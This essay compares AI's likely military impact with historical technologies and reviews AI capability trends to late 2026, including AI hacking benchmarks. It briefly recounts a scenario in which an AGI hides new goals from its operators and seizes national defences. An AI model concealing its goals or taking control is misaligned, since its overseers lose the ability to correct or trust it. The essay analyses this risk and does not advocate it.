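Horowitz compares AI to the internal combustion engine as well as to electricity, and the engine also took decades to change war. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886. The British army first sent tanks into battle in September 1916, on the Somme, where they moved at walking pace and often broke down. The engine's most dramatic effect on the balance of power came in 1940, 54 years after Benz's patent. American factories also took 54 years to get from the first dynamo to their surge in productivity. But the campaign of 1940 took only six weeks. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May, and France, which had one of the strongest armies in the world, signed an armistice on 22 June.

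The fall of France is strong evidence that a technology can spread slowly and still change the balance of power too quickly for everyone to adapt. Germany won even though most of its tanks were worse than the best French ones, which also counts against the expectation that the side with the best machines will win.

### The tanks of 1940

Murray and O'Leary (2002), in *Military Transformation and Legacy Forces*, a study for the American defence department, count 2,439 German tanks against 3,209 French and 310 British ones. About 60 per cent of the German tanks were Mark Is, which carried only machine guns, or Mark IIs, which had a small 20 mm cannon. Germany had 627 of its best tanks, the Mark III and Mark IV. France had 674 modern tanks, which had better guns and armour but were slower and broke down more often. The French army had about 300,000 motor vehicles. The German army had about 120,000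 and moved most of its supplies by horse. By both counts, France had adopted the engine more widely than Germany.

The Germans had organised their tanks better. German tank crews had radio receivers, so a platoon leader could direct them by voice during a battle. German armoured divisions could also call for dive bombers, which arrived after 45 to 75 minutes on average. Most French tanks had no radio, and their commanders often had to load the gun as well as lead. The French army had spread many of its tanks in small groups to support infantry, and it formed some of its armoured divisions too late to train them properly. It formed one in March 1940 and another, under Charles de Gaulle, after the German attack had begun. On 17 May de Gaulle's 200 tanks drove the Germans out of the village of Montcornet, but no other unit supported them, German aircraft attacked, and they had to retreat.

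Germany had worked out how to use tanks before it had any. The Treaty of Versailles banned them after the First World War, and the army instead set up 57 committees to study the war. Its 1933 manual gave tanks an important role when it did not own one. Heinz Guderian, who later led the breakthrough in France, said in his memoirs that he first saw a tank on a visit to Sweden, after the general staff had put him in charge of armoured warfare. In spring 1935 the staff ran an exercise with an imaginary armoured corps, several months before the army had a real armoured division.

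Only ten of the 136 German divisions in the west were armoured. Most of the others marched on foot and looked much like the German divisions of 1918. Murray and O'Leary conclude that a military can transform its capabilities by changing a small part of its forces, if the rest share the same doctrine. They note that infantry made the crucial breakthrough on the river Meuse, and that the tanks crossed about 15 hours later, when engineers had built bridges. But the infantry regiments belonged to the armoured divisions, so this example supports their conclusion less than they suggest. It is better evidence for putting tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers in the same division.

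The engine still mattered. In March 1918 the German army broke through the British lines with infantry tactics similar to those it used in 1940, and advanced about 40 miles. But the attackers were on foot and outran their guns and supplies, while Allied reserves arrived by rail and lorry and closed the gap. In 1940 German tanks reached the Channel within a week of crossing the Meuse and cut off the best Allied troops before the French could react. The French also had engines in 1940, but they lacked the tactics needed to use them effectively.

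Germany also had a clear technological lead in the air. *A Clash of Military Cultures*, a comparison of the French and German armies, describes the French ground forces as well equipped but badly used, and the German air force as superior in numbers and quality. Comparing only the tanks therefore makes technology look less important than it was.

### How much was luck?

Geoffrey Wawro, a military historian interviewed in *Success of the German Army*, calls the victory "almost accidental". Hitler had first planned to attack through central Belgium, where the best French troops expected to fight. Bad weather delayed him, and in January 1940 a German aircraft carrying part of the plans came down in Belgium. The following month the Germans moved their main attack south to the Ardennes. French generals thought a modern army could hardly cross these wooded hills, and one of their weakest armies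 held the other side.

Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* that the French lost because of a few avoidable errors and could have won if they had expected the attack in the Ardennes. He points to Hannut in Belgium, where French tanks briefly beat German ones on 13 May. Karl-Heinz Frieser (1995) also denies in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the German victory was inevitable, and judges that both countries had solid military systems and sound plans.

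Tony Judt, who reviewed May's book in The New York Review of Books in 2001, thought the errors had deeper causes. The French had beaten the weaker German tanks at Hannut, but that victory did not give France a reserve, better supplies or a working chain of command. Judt compared 1940 with the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, when the French had a better rifle than their enemies but had not trained their soldiers to use it, and lost just as suddenly. He quoted Michael Howard's judgement that the defeat of 1870 came from "a faulty military system" as well as from bad commanders.

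Judt is right on one point, because some of what looks like luck was the result of organisation. The German plan assumed that the French would rush into Belgium, and they did. On 30 April the French military attaché in Switzerland warned that the attack would come at Sedan, on the edge of the Ardennes, between 8 and 10 May. May himself found that the French, unlike the Germans, had no staff whose job was to sift and share such reports. Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, stresses how slowly the Allied commanders responded, though he thinks historians struggle to accept how much depended on chance.

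But the Germans did not expect such a victory either. Most of their generals objected to the plan, because the French could easily have cut the narrow roads that supplied the tanks. Guderian called its success "almost a miracle". If the campaign could have gone the other way, it is still evidence that a slowly spreading technology can produce a sudden collapse, but it is little evidence of how often to expect one. The advantage was also temporary. Britain fought on behind the Channel, and in 1941 the same methods failed to defeat the Soviet Union, which had far more tanks and much more room to retreat.

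### The navy that invented the aircraft carrier

Britain and France had tanks before Germany did, and the Royal Navy similarly had the first aircraft carrier. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz explains its failure to make the most of the invention by its success with battleships. It was the best in the world at using them, and its admirals had built their careers on them. The American and Japanese navies were still rising and had less invested in the battleship, so they found it easier to see that carriers could attack on their own. (The Royal Navy also had a more mundane problem. For most of the years between the wars, the Royal Air Force controlled the planes that flew from its carriers.)

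Horowitz's account slightly underrates the British. In November 1940, 21 slow biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour of Taranto. But Japan used carriers on a much larger scale, sending six across the Pacific to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Six months later, at the Battle of Midway, both navies knew how to use carriers, yet American carrier aircraft sank four of those six within about a day, and the United States lost one carrier. If a few expensive ships hold most of a navy's power, the balance can change suddenly even between equals.

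Few countries have managed to copy carrier warfare. According to Horowitz, the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 he thought China was only beginning to become competent after 20 years of work. The ship is expensive to build, and learning to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet takes years. Britain's experience with carriers is one reason Horowitz worries that the United States will be slow to use AI.

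### From control rooms to guided bombs

Britain survived the summer of 1940 partly because it had combined several new technologies. Radar stations detected German aircraft, and control rooms gathered the reports by telephone. People there used maps and counters to do work that computers would do later, and controllers directed fighters by radio. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, treats this as the first successful modern "battle network", a system that finds targets and passes them to weapons.

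Electronic computers came out of the same war. From 1944 the Colossus machines at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, helped codebreakers read German teleprinter messages. The US Army paid for another early computer, ENIAC, to calculate tables for aiming artillery, but its builders finished it only when the fighting was nearly or already over. By 1958 the US Air Force was using computers to collect radar reports and guide fighters towards Soviet bombers. In 1971 Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip and led to computers small enough to fit inside a missile.

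The first guided weapons did not need digital computers. Watts's earlier talk, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (2006), describes two successes from 1943. In May an aircraft sank a German submarine with a torpedo that homed on sound, and in September German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with two radio-controlled bombs. But the electronics remained unreliable for decades. The American Sparrow air-to-air missile did badly in Vietnam with vacuum tubes and hand-soldered circuits, while a version with solid-state electronics worked very well in 1991.

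Laser-guided bombs worked much sooner. An airman points a laser at the target, a sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflection, and fins steer the bomb towards it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American aircraft had flown 871 missions against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam by 1972 and lost 11 planes without knocking it out. Laser-guided bombs knocked it out in May of that year.

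The effect was large because the number of bombs needed falls much faster than accuracy improves. Air forces measure accuracy by the circular error probable, *c*, the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half the bombs land. If the bombs scatter at random around that point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one of them lands within *r* metres of it is

1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²).

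Watts says a bomb has to land within about three or four metres of a concrete aircraft shelter to break it open reliably. Murray and O'Leary put the error of early guided weapons at 20 metres and call this a tenfold improvement, which implies about 200 metres for ordinary bombs. If *r* is four metres, an air force would need on average about 3,600 bombs for one hit when *c* is 200 metres, 37 when it is 20 metres and two when it is four. The first drop is roughly hundredfold, which fits the claim in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer* that laser guidance made bombs 100 times more effective. So a steady improvement in accuracy can allow one aircraft to do a job that previously took an entire air force.

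The US Air Force nevertheless did not build its plans around these bombs until 1991. Watts blames this partly on the bombs' need for clear air and partly on fighter pilots, who prized individual skill in dive bombing. Submariners had adopted homing torpedoes soon after the Second World War because they had no other good way to hit a submarine that could turn and dive. Pilots attacking fixed targets such as bridges had no such reason to change. American tank crews, whose guns already hit most of what they aimed at, still had not replaced them with guided missiles when Watts wrote.

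Having more guided weapons was not enough either. By Murray and O'Leary's figures, American forces used nearly 29,000 in the Vietnam campaigns of 1972 and only about 9,300 in the Gulf War of 1991. In Vietnam the weapons helped stop a North Vietnamese offensive, but the South still lost the war in 1975. In 1991 a small group of planners used them to open the way for older aircraft. Stealth aircraft put a single bomb on each of several Iraqi air-defence centres, though intelligence officers had recommended six or more for each. Decoy drones then tempted the Iraqis to switch on their radars, and conventional aircraft destroyed many of the radars. The coalition lost one plane in that night's attacks.

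The Soviet Union had understood the possibilities before most American officers did. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov said that accurate long-range weapons and automated reconnaissance could bring the effects of conventional weapons closer to those of nuclear ones. But the Soviet Union never built a comparable system. Watts noted in 2007 that only the United States had been able to field one that worked worldwide, partly because the navigation satellites it required cost so much to maintain. By contrast, other countries had copied German armoured divisions within a few years.

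Whether a state adopts guided bombs probably depends on more than cost. In *Who Gets Smart?*, Kahn and Horowitz (2023) collected data on the bombs' spread from 1960 to 2017 and proposed that a state's form of government, the threats it faces and its interest in obeying the laws of war all matter.

### What the dates show

The table compares these cases. "Widely fielded" means the leading armed forces had the equipment in large numbers, even if they used it badly.

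| | First working example | First combat use | Widely fielded | Campaign that showed its effect | Years from combat use to that campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion engine on land | 1886 (car) | 1916 (tank) | Late 1930s | 1940 | 24 |
| Aircraft carrier | 1918 | 1918 | Late 1930s | 1941 | 23 |
| Radar with control rooms | 1935 (radar trial) | 1940 | 1940 (Britain) | 1940 | 0 |
| Guided bomb | 1943 | 1943 | After 1991 | 1991 | 48 |
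| Laser-guided bomb | 1960s | 1968 | After 1991 | 1991 | 23 |

The lags in the last column follow no reliable pattern. Three are 23 or 24 years, but the figure for laser-guided bombs would be four years if the count ended with their successes in 1972. The British built their radar network in about five years because they expected to be bombed.

The fourth column is more useful. Tanks and carriers were common before anyone won a great victory with them, but guided bombs had their great success when they made up only about 8 per cent of the bombs dropped, and armoured divisions were a similar share of the German army in 1940. How far a technology has spread is therefore a poor guide to how soon it will upset the balance of power. This is a problem for defence analysts who are reassured by slow diffusion. An engine or a radio may take decades to spread, but a country that already has both can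 combine them quickly. Germany went from its first tank battalions to the defeat of Poland in about five years.

Outsiders may also miss the change. *Dreadnought* was obviously a new kind of ship, but Germany's advantage in 1940 lay in its training, radio drill and command, which a count of tanks did not measure. Counting each side's computer chips or AI models could mislead governments in the same way.

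AI-risk writers have a different problem, which is that the inventor often lost. Britain and France had tanks in 1916 and Germany formed its first real tank battalions in about 1934, so their lead, *L*, was 18 years. Germany then needed about five years to field a force that could fight a war of rapid movement, and the Allies had not managed it after 24. Their window was therefore at most

18 + 5 − 24 = −1 year.

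An 18-year lead in tanks gave no advantage because Germany learned to use them faster. Germany also needed much more than tanks to win in 1940, including engineers to bridge the Meuse, aircraft, and infantry to hold the ground the tanks had taken.

Sudden victories on land also seem to require an opponent that has not made the same changes. In Ukraine, cheap electronics have given both armies precise weapons. Wirtz repeats a claim that drones had destroyed two-thirds of the Russian tanks lost there, and notes that drones work better with artillery support. These weapons have greatly changed how armies fight, but after more than three years of war neither side had broken the other's army.

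## What each side assumes about AI

People who agree about the history of the atomic bomb, the conquistadors and electricity can still disagree about which one AI will resemble, because they make different assumptions about AI. Writers differ over whether "AI" means systems like today's or superintelligence, and whether it will be a tool or something that acts on its own plans. They also disagree about whether AI can supply the engineers, factories and organisation whose absence slowed earlier technologies, and whether to focus on the most likely outcome or the worst plausible one.

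### Which AI?

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, is writing about AI that already exists. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) describes all of it, including ChatGPT, as automated prediction, which uses stored data to fill in missing information. Lindsay divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. A weather program can predict the chance of rain, but it cannot decide whether you should take an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet. When prediction becomes easier, good data and good judgement become more valuable, just as cheap bread increases the demand for butter. Electricity is a natural comparison on this view, and Lindsay uses it. He thinks most firms are using AI as early factories used electricity, when they replaced the steam engine with a dynamo, and have yet to reorganise their work as factories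 later did with the assembly line.

In 2023 Lindsay called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "still just science fiction", and *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) put the chance of its appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. AGI usually means AI that at least matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but his definition requires a single system to exceed human abilities in all areas. An AI could fail that test and still plan a military campaign better than any general staff, so his estimate, even if correct, would not make electricity the right comparison.

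Lindsay's main reason is philosophical. He quotes John Haugeland's 1979 remark that "computers don't give a damn", and argues that today's language models still cannot make moral or institutional commitments. Judgement, which for him includes goals, values and norms, therefore remains as human a function as it was in the Bronze Age. An AI-risk writer can reply that a machine may not need to care. A homing torpedo sinks submarines without caring, and Lindsay accepts that computers beat people at chess. He could answer that chess has a fixed goal, whereas governments at war argue about what they want and change their minds. But a few leaders could choose the goal and let the AI work out how to reach it. The need for human judgement would then prevent an AI from running a war without instructions, but would do little to slow a government that had settled on its goal.

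Lindsay also objects that accounts of AGI contradict themselves, and that anything follows from a contradiction. His examples come from a book in which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others predict both that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with great precision. But these predictions are compatible if one side has the precise machines and the other has the unreliable intelligence.

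The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become far more capable than it is now, yet they compare it to electricity and the internet rather than the bomb. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) leaves military AI aside, but their reasoning clearly bears on it. They think most of the limits on what AI can achieve lie outside the AI. Narayanan's example is the weather, which is chaotic, so no intelligence could predict it precisely a year ahead. He thinks many tasks have limits of this kind and that people are already close to them. In war, though, a small improvement may be enough. An AI that cannot foresee the course of a war could still guess the enemy's next move slightly more often than the enemy guesses the next move of the AI's side.

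### A tool or an actor?

The conquistadors come into the debate because an AI with plans of its own might negotiate, recruit allies and change sides, which a bomb or an electric motor cannot do. Kokotajlo's lessons are about what a small group can do by directing other people's armies. If AI is only a tool, most of them do not apply to the AI, though they might apply to a small group of people using it.

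Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They say their view is a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. The recommendation may be sensible, but it does not support the prediction, because people often fail to do what they should. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this in a later guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where they say that human choices could still produce radically different futures. These include the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

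Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also calls AI a tool, but he does not expect it to stay one. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) writes that continued progress makes it more likely that "this tool itself becomes independent". He also writes that an AI may soon be able to develop its own successor. So a writer can accept the comparison with electricity for present systems and still expect it to fail later.

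Ben Zweibelson argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, that AGI would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, mainly because it would be an actor rather than a tool. He points out that a nuclear bomb does only what people designed it to do, and "cannot suddenly decide it wants to be something else". He thinks AGI could choose new goals and hide them from its operators. In the story that opens his article, an American AGI tells the country's leaders that only it can protect them from a Chinese one, and it takes control of the national defences in May 2030. The Chinese AGI treats this as a threat, and within hours the two systems have destroyed each other and nearly all advanced technology. Before the fighting starts, the American AGI behaves more like Cortés than like a bomb, because it gains an army by offering protection against a feared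 neighbour.

But Zweibelson also says that the first nation to build AGI may immediately gain an unprecedented military advantage. That advantage would last only while the AGI obeyed, and if it didn't obey, that nation would be the first to lose control. Comparing AI to the bomb assumes that the owner keeps control of it, but Zweibelson warns that the owner might not. Both could be true at different times, but a writer who uses both the comparison and the warning needs to say how long the AGI would obey and what its owner could do with it in the meantime.

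Even an AI with its own plans would need some skill at getting people to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that human abilities evolved for life on the African savanna, not for forecasting, so there is little reason to think people are near the limit of what is possible. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that this reply is irrelevant because human ability depends mainly on learning and tools, and people will have AI tools too.

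The prediction about persuasion weakens the conquistador comparison less than it might seem to. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés for what looked like good reasons. Similarly, an AI that offered a government real help against its enemies would not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests.

### Could AI build what it needs?

Electricity could not be widely used until people had designed the motors and factories it needed. If AI could design its own equipment, train its operators and reorganise the institutions that used it, the slow adoption of electricity would be a much weaker reason to expect AI to be adopted slowly. Aschenbrenner assumes something close to this when he expects robot factories to multiply quickly.

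Lindsay gives several reasons to doubt it. The first comes from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed defence against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could trust its software to work the first time, because engineers could not test it under realistic conditions or know what decoys the enemy would use. Military software usually became reliable through repairs in the field. The navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

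Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, but Lindsay thinks modern machine learning has a similar problem. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, such as plentiful data, clear feedback and a pattern that changes slowly. Lindsay finds that war makes seven of them hard to meet. The exception is tolerance of error, but nuclear operations and hostage rescues lack that too. If AI makes war faster, it also makes the patterns change faster, which makes war less suitable for machine learning.

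Lindsay therefore expects AI to work best where military work resembles office work, such as in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He also expects it to make armed forces more dependent on people, who will have to collect the data, repair the systems and decide what to predict. In his view, enemies will try to corrupt the data or move the fighting to places the AI was not trained for.

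This argument is strong against AI that needs people to maintain it. An AI that could find and correct its own faults within minutes would do the job of Parnas's programmers even during a missile war. It would still lack data about a kind of war that had never happened, but so would the people on the other side, and the outcome would depend on which side adapted faster.

Lindsay makes a similar assumption when he says that an army of the future will not be fighting an army of the present. A swarm of AI drones could quickly destroy a modern company of soldiers, but he doubts that such a company would still exist in an economy able to build the swarm. He accepts that Cortés's conquest was one-sided, as was the Battle of Omdurman in 1898, where a British-led army with machine guns crushed a Sudanese one, but he calls them "exceptional outliers". His reasoning works if both sides modernise at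 roughly the same time. If AI greatly speeds up military research, as Aschenbrenner expects, a rival only a year or two behind might be as outmatched as the company facing the drones.

Narayanan and Kapoor think faster research would not remove the delay. They divide progress into four stages: better AI methods, useful products, early adoption and the reorganisation of work. In a talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering. He also gave the example of new medicines, which need clinical trials that computing in a laboratory cannot replace. These trials can involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years.

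In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In the 2026 talk, however, Narayanan said it holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improvement as a possible cause. He does not think self-improvement would automatically produce superintelligence. It might be little more than automated trial and error, or it might replace the work of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. He expects that in the near term it could make AI much faster and more efficient, but not as creative as people. Still, his qualification gives AI-risk writers a case in which the comparison with electricity might fail. Alexander treats self-improvement as central to the disagreement for the same reason.

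Some of these delays would probably be shorter in war. Medical trials take years partly because of biology and partly because society insists on safety. A frightened government can relax safety rules for weapons, but it still needs time to build factories. The delay also depends on the kind of attack. In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a competition over whose organisations can adopt AI, which fits the history of electricity. But he expects adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare, because it already moves at machine speed and logistics do not slow it down.

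In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AGI would be an information technology, like electricity or the first digital computers, and would have a military effect only when someone integrated it with hardware or infrastructure. This is a good reason to expect delays in fighter aircraft, but a weaker one for the pipelines and water plants she also mentions. Their owners have already connected them to computer networks, so an attacker can use hardware that is already installed.

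### The likeliest outcome or the worst

Two writers could agree that military AI has a 90 per cent chance of developing like electricity and a 10 per cent chance of arriving like the bomb, yet still choose different analogies. One might choose electricity because she wants to know what will probably happen, and the other the bomb because he wants to know what could destroy the country. Historical evidence can't settle their disagreement, which is about which question to answer.

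In a 2018 forecast, Horowitz mostly answers the first question, while the officials in *AI 2027* ask the second. In a passage that Lindsay quotes, they wonder what would happen if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, or if a six-month lead left an opponent "blind and defenseless". A defence ministry can reasonably ask these questions without predicting that either thing will happen.

Zweibelson moves between the two questions. He forecasts AGI within about a decade, but he calls a nuclear strike to stop a rival from getting it "plausible", which could mean almost any probability. His opening story requires both countries to build AGI, the American one to gain control of the defences, the Chinese one to respond by attacking, and the fighting to ruin nearly all advanced technology. If each of these four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have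 about a 6 per cent chance. Other sequences could end in disaster, so the total risk might be higher. A 6 per cent risk would be enough to worry any government, but the story would still be a poor guide to what will probably happen.

Other AI-risk writers claim that catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky, whom Lindsay also quotes, says the "most likely result" of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions is that everyone on Earth will die. That claim needs evidence about probability, and the principle that governments should prepare for the worst does not support it. Lindsay's estimate of nearly zero also needs strong evidence, because it would make preparing for AGI almost pointless. His argument about whether computers can care does not seem strong enough to justify that confidence.

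### Writers who do not fit the camps

The table shows how some of these writers combine their assumptions. The third column lists who would have to supply the factories, organisation or other help that AI needs.

| Writer | AI discussed | Who supplies what it needs | Tool or actor | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz (2018) | Narrow AI | People | Tool | Electricity, combustion engine |
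| Narayanan and Kapoor | Well beyond today's, but not superintelligence | Mostly people | Tool | Electricity |
| Dumbacher | AGI | People | Mostly a tool | Electricity, early computers |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | Largely the AI | A tool, if its owner can control it | Atomic bomb, Gulf War |
| Kokotajlo (2020) | AI with modest advantages over people | Human allies | Actor | Conquistadors |
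| Zweibelson | AGI | Largely the AI | Both | Worse than nuclear weapons |

A writer's profession doesn't reliably predict which comparison they will choose. Dafoe, who co-wrote the main study comparing military AI to electricity, is an AI governance researcher. Grace, who has spent years studying the risks of advanced AI, doubted that AI has a natural threshold like the bomb's. Zweibelson published his warning with a military university's press. Horowitz has also worked on more than narrow AI, editing *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) with Mitre and other colleagues. Its contributors consider whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities.

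*AI as Normal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor's view and that of *AI 2027* as two coherent accounts of how technology affects society, and warns that a compromise between them risks being inconsistent. The warning is fair if the compromise is a vague belief that AI will be fairly fast and fairly dangerous. But it is consistent to expect AI to change most of the economy slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and also to fear that one military use of it will arrive too quickly for a rival to respond. The combustion engine, for example, took decades to spread and then helped Germany defeat France in six weeks.

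## What AI's record to late 2026 shows

By late 2026 the best AI systems had been improving at a steady overall rate for two years, but their ability to break into computers, which has obvious military uses, had improved faster than its earlier trend. Other companies were publishing models that matched the leaders' abilities of a few months earlier. These are measurements of AI rather than armies, so they test the comparison with the bomb much better than the comparisons with the conquistadors or the Gulf War.

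### General ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It does this because tests wear out. Once most new models score close to 100 per cent, a test can no longer show which of them is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, on a single scale. A model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, which in its standard form is

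1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

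OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then the best score has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. An Epoch AI analysis that split the data at April 2024 also found that the pace roughly doubled, from about eight points a year before that date to 15 after it.

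The nearest thing to a jump came at the same time. The record stood at 130.0 in June 2024, and two OpenAI models raised it to 136.6 in September and 142.7 in December. At the earlier rate of six points a year, that 12.7-point gain would have taken about 25 months, but it took six. By the measure that AI Impacts applied to explosives, this is a discontinuity of about 19 months even if both steps count as one, compared with roughly 7,000 years for the atomic bomb. From then until the summer of 2026, no new record beat the previous one by much more than three points, which is less than three months' progress at the new rate.

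A straight line on the ECI can still mean very fast change in what AI can do. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research non-profit. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. If the relationship between the two measures still holds, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase, which would take an AI from one-hour tasks to tasks of about a full working day.

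The index might also reveal a self-reinforcing lead. If five points equal one doubling, Bostrom's model implies that the ECI should rise in a straight line while people do the research and bend upwards once AI does much of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests using the method to detect such an acceleration. The line bent once, in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and had not bent again by August 2026. Extending it to 1 January 2027 predicts a record score of about 170, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 166 to 176. A model scoring far above 176 by then would be the kind of evidence AI-risk writers need.

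*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that such a line can show so much. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It adds that a shared measurement flaw might explain why both the ECI and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024. If the units are unreliable, the index cannot prove either that progress was smooth or that it accelerated.

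Success at a single task can change suddenly even while the index rises steadily, so a general staff that watched only the index would not notice the change. If success at some military task follows the curve above, with *s* at 0.5, a model's success rate goes from about 8 per cent to 92 per cent as its ECI rises from five points below the task's difficulty to five points above it. At the present rate, that rise would take less than nine months.

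### Breaking into computers

The best evidence of something like this comes from hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates how long human experts would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute thought the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut that doubling time to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

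AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests had become too easy to measure how far ahead it was.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, on a combined score from about 15 tests. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Most of the tests measured exploit development, which means writing code that takes advantage of a weakness in software. Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that let an attacker run any code on the target, but Mythos Preview often could. Epoch AI found much less evidence of a leap in finding weaknesses, since earlier models were already good at it.

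OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. It also reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 78.5 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

One reason for sudden gains in hacking is that an attack has many steps, and failure at any of them can end it. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker can take over in 32 steps. If a model has the same chance of success at every step, its chance of finishing is that figure raised to the 32nd power.

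| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An improvement from 90 to 98 per cent per step, which might look modest on an ordinary test, turns an attack that nearly always fails into one that works half the time. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, and quotes the institute as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 in three. In the simple model, those results correspond to success rates of about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent per step. Real attacks are less regular, and AI models often get stuck at one particular step.

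A seven-month lead on a trend is tiny compared with the atomic bomb's, but the change in method may be similar to replacing a fleet of bombers with one aircraft. AISI estimates that an expert could already carry out the attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network, in about 20 hours. A state can now have software attempt thousands of such attacks at once. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it. AISI says its results do not show how well these abilities would work against defended systems, which are the ones a military would most want to attack.

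### How quickly others catch up

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, and no AI model has led for nearly that long. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year from March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Open-weight models give another measure of copying. Their developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run them, which means an ability stops being exclusive once an open model has it, if not before. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January. Those two figures don't match well, because eight points is about seven months' progress at 14 points a year. The size of the gap depends partly on which models one compares. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company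 Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, a little over four months after a closed OpenAI model had passed that level.

For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on short tasks. On The Last Ones, a longer simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model at the time. Its lag there was therefore probably longer than the overall range of four to seven months.

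Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest estimate, from October 2026, which puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder, found a lag of 5.7 months across 291 tasks.

| Follower | Ability | Lag, months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
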